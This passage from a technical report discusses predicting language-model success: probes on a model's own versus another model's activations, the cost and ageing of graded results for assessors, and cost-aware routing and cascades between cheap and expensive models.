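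On complete test sets, using a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over using another model's. On factual questions, the other model's activations worked about as well for two of the three models, and in mathematics they worked as well for all three.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models obscured a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If model B usually succeeds where model A does, a probe that detects whether B can answer correctly will also predict A's success most of the time, even if it detects nothing about A.

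They therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, the probe on the model's own activations now did better, by about 5%. There was still no advantage in mathematics, where any model that can read a problem can also gauge its difficulty. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that a model retrieves facts from memory as it processes the question. Whether a particular model has memorised a singer's birth year depends on its training, so it cannot be determined from another model's activations.

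This test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On the selected questions, model A fails whenever model B succeeds, so anything the probe has learned about B misleads it about A. The self-reading probe could therefore appear better even if A's activations contained nothing special. But the outside probe had the same disadvantage in mathematics, where the self-reading probe did no better, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

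For an owner, the effect is small. Nobody knows beforehand on which questions the models will disagree, and all the probes were much less accurate on those questions. On the full range of questions, an outside probe was nearly as good. Users who can't see a commercial model's activations or log probabilities might therefore be able to have an open model read each question, and train a probe on the open model's activations to predict the commercial model's marked results. Ashuach and colleagues tested only open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the method would need checking on a much stronger system.

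### Marked results and new versions

An assessor has to be trained on graded runs, which cost money. Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 results for each model and dataset. At $0.104 per run, that many results cost $1,040, which a company with millions of instances would soon recover. At $5.50 per run, they cost $55,000, not including the cost of checking whether the agent's work was correct. Training data is hardest to get for expensive agents, the ones on which assessors would save the most money.

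A model can state a confidence without any marked results, but the experiments on agents show that its owner needs some to correct its overconfidence. A few hundred are enough to fit a correction with one or two constants, whereas a classifier with hundreds of features may need many more.

The marked results also go out of date. If an update raises an agent's success rate from 35% to 60%, an assessor trained on the old version will underestimate the new one by 25 percentage points on average. Its ranking of the tasks may remain useful, since tasks that were hard for the old version are likely to be hard for the new one. But if the update completely fixes one type of failure, the assessor will still reject those tasks. Self-estimates can change with the model because the new version produces them, although their calibration may change too.

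*100 instances is all you need* (2024) reduces the work for each new model by training one assessor on the results of many earlier models. The assessor's inputs are the features of an instance and a model's results on about 100 reference instances. A new model then has to attempt only the reference instances, and its pattern of successes and failures shows which earlier models it resembles. At $5.50 per run, this costs $550 rather than $55,000. On questions similar to the training data, the method predicted about as well as assessors trained on the new model's full results. Predictions were worse on unfamiliar types of question, whichever method the researchers used.

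Xiao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that changing the model causes less of a problem than changing the task. Their general predictor worked well on two models it was not trained on. When they moved it from exam questions to trivia, its AUROC was as high as that of a predictor trained on trivia (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data lowered the ECE to 0.031. This predictor was given the answers as input, so an assessor without them may transfer less well.

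Features of the instance also cannot show whether the model has memorised a particular answer. Two questions about the birth years of little-known singers may have identical ratings on every ADeLe scale, although the model has memorised only one of the answers. The factual results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a probe on the model's activations could tell the two questions apart.

### Routing between models

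The most common practical use of assessors is probably routing, which means choosing a model for each instance before running any of them. An assessor can estimate every model's chance of success with little more compute than it needs to estimate one model's.

The router can weigh success against cost as Lugoloobi and colleagues did with probes. If a success is worth V, it picks the model with the highest value of

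p · V − C

where p is the model's predicted chance of success and C the cost of running it. Suppose a success is worth $1, a cheap model costs $0.01 per run and an expensive one $0.104. For an instance on which the assessor gives the cheap model 90% and the expensive one 95%, the extra 5 percentage points are worth $0.05, less than the additional $0.094, so the router picks the cheap model. With 30% and 60%, the difference is worth $0.30 and the router picks the expensive one. If both chances were below 1%, neither run would be worth its cost and the router would decline the instance.

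Self-estimates from different models may not be comparable, but an assessor trained on graded results from all the models makes all its predictions on one scale, the observed success rate.

The agreement that Ashuach and colleagues measured shows where the benefit of routing comes from. Suppose two models are both right on 55% of questions and both wrong on 25%. The expensive model alone is right on 15%, and the cheap one alone on 5%. The expensive model then has a success rate of 70% and the cheap one 60%. A perfect router would use the expensive model only for the 15% where it alone succeeds:

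| Policy | Success rate | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 60% | $0.010 |
| Always the expensive model | 70% | $0.104 |
| Perfect router | 75% | $0.024 |

The router's success rate is only 5 percentage points higher than the expensive model's, but the router costs 77% less. On 80% of questions, both models succeed or both fail, so the cheap model is the better choice.

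A real router will achieve less, because its choice matters only on questions where the models disagree, and even the probes that read the model itself were much less accurate on those questions. A router that picks the highest of several uncertain estimates also tends to pick one that is too high, so the chosen model will succeed less often than predicted. An owner can measure this bias by grading a sample of the routed instances.

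A cascade can catch some of these mistakes because it has the cheap model's answer to examine, whereas a router avoids paying for a failed first attempt. When the two are combined, the router can decline hopeless instances and send the obviously hard ones to the expensive model. The cascade can then use the cheap model's log probabilities, where the provider returns them, to decide which of the remaining answers need a second attempt.
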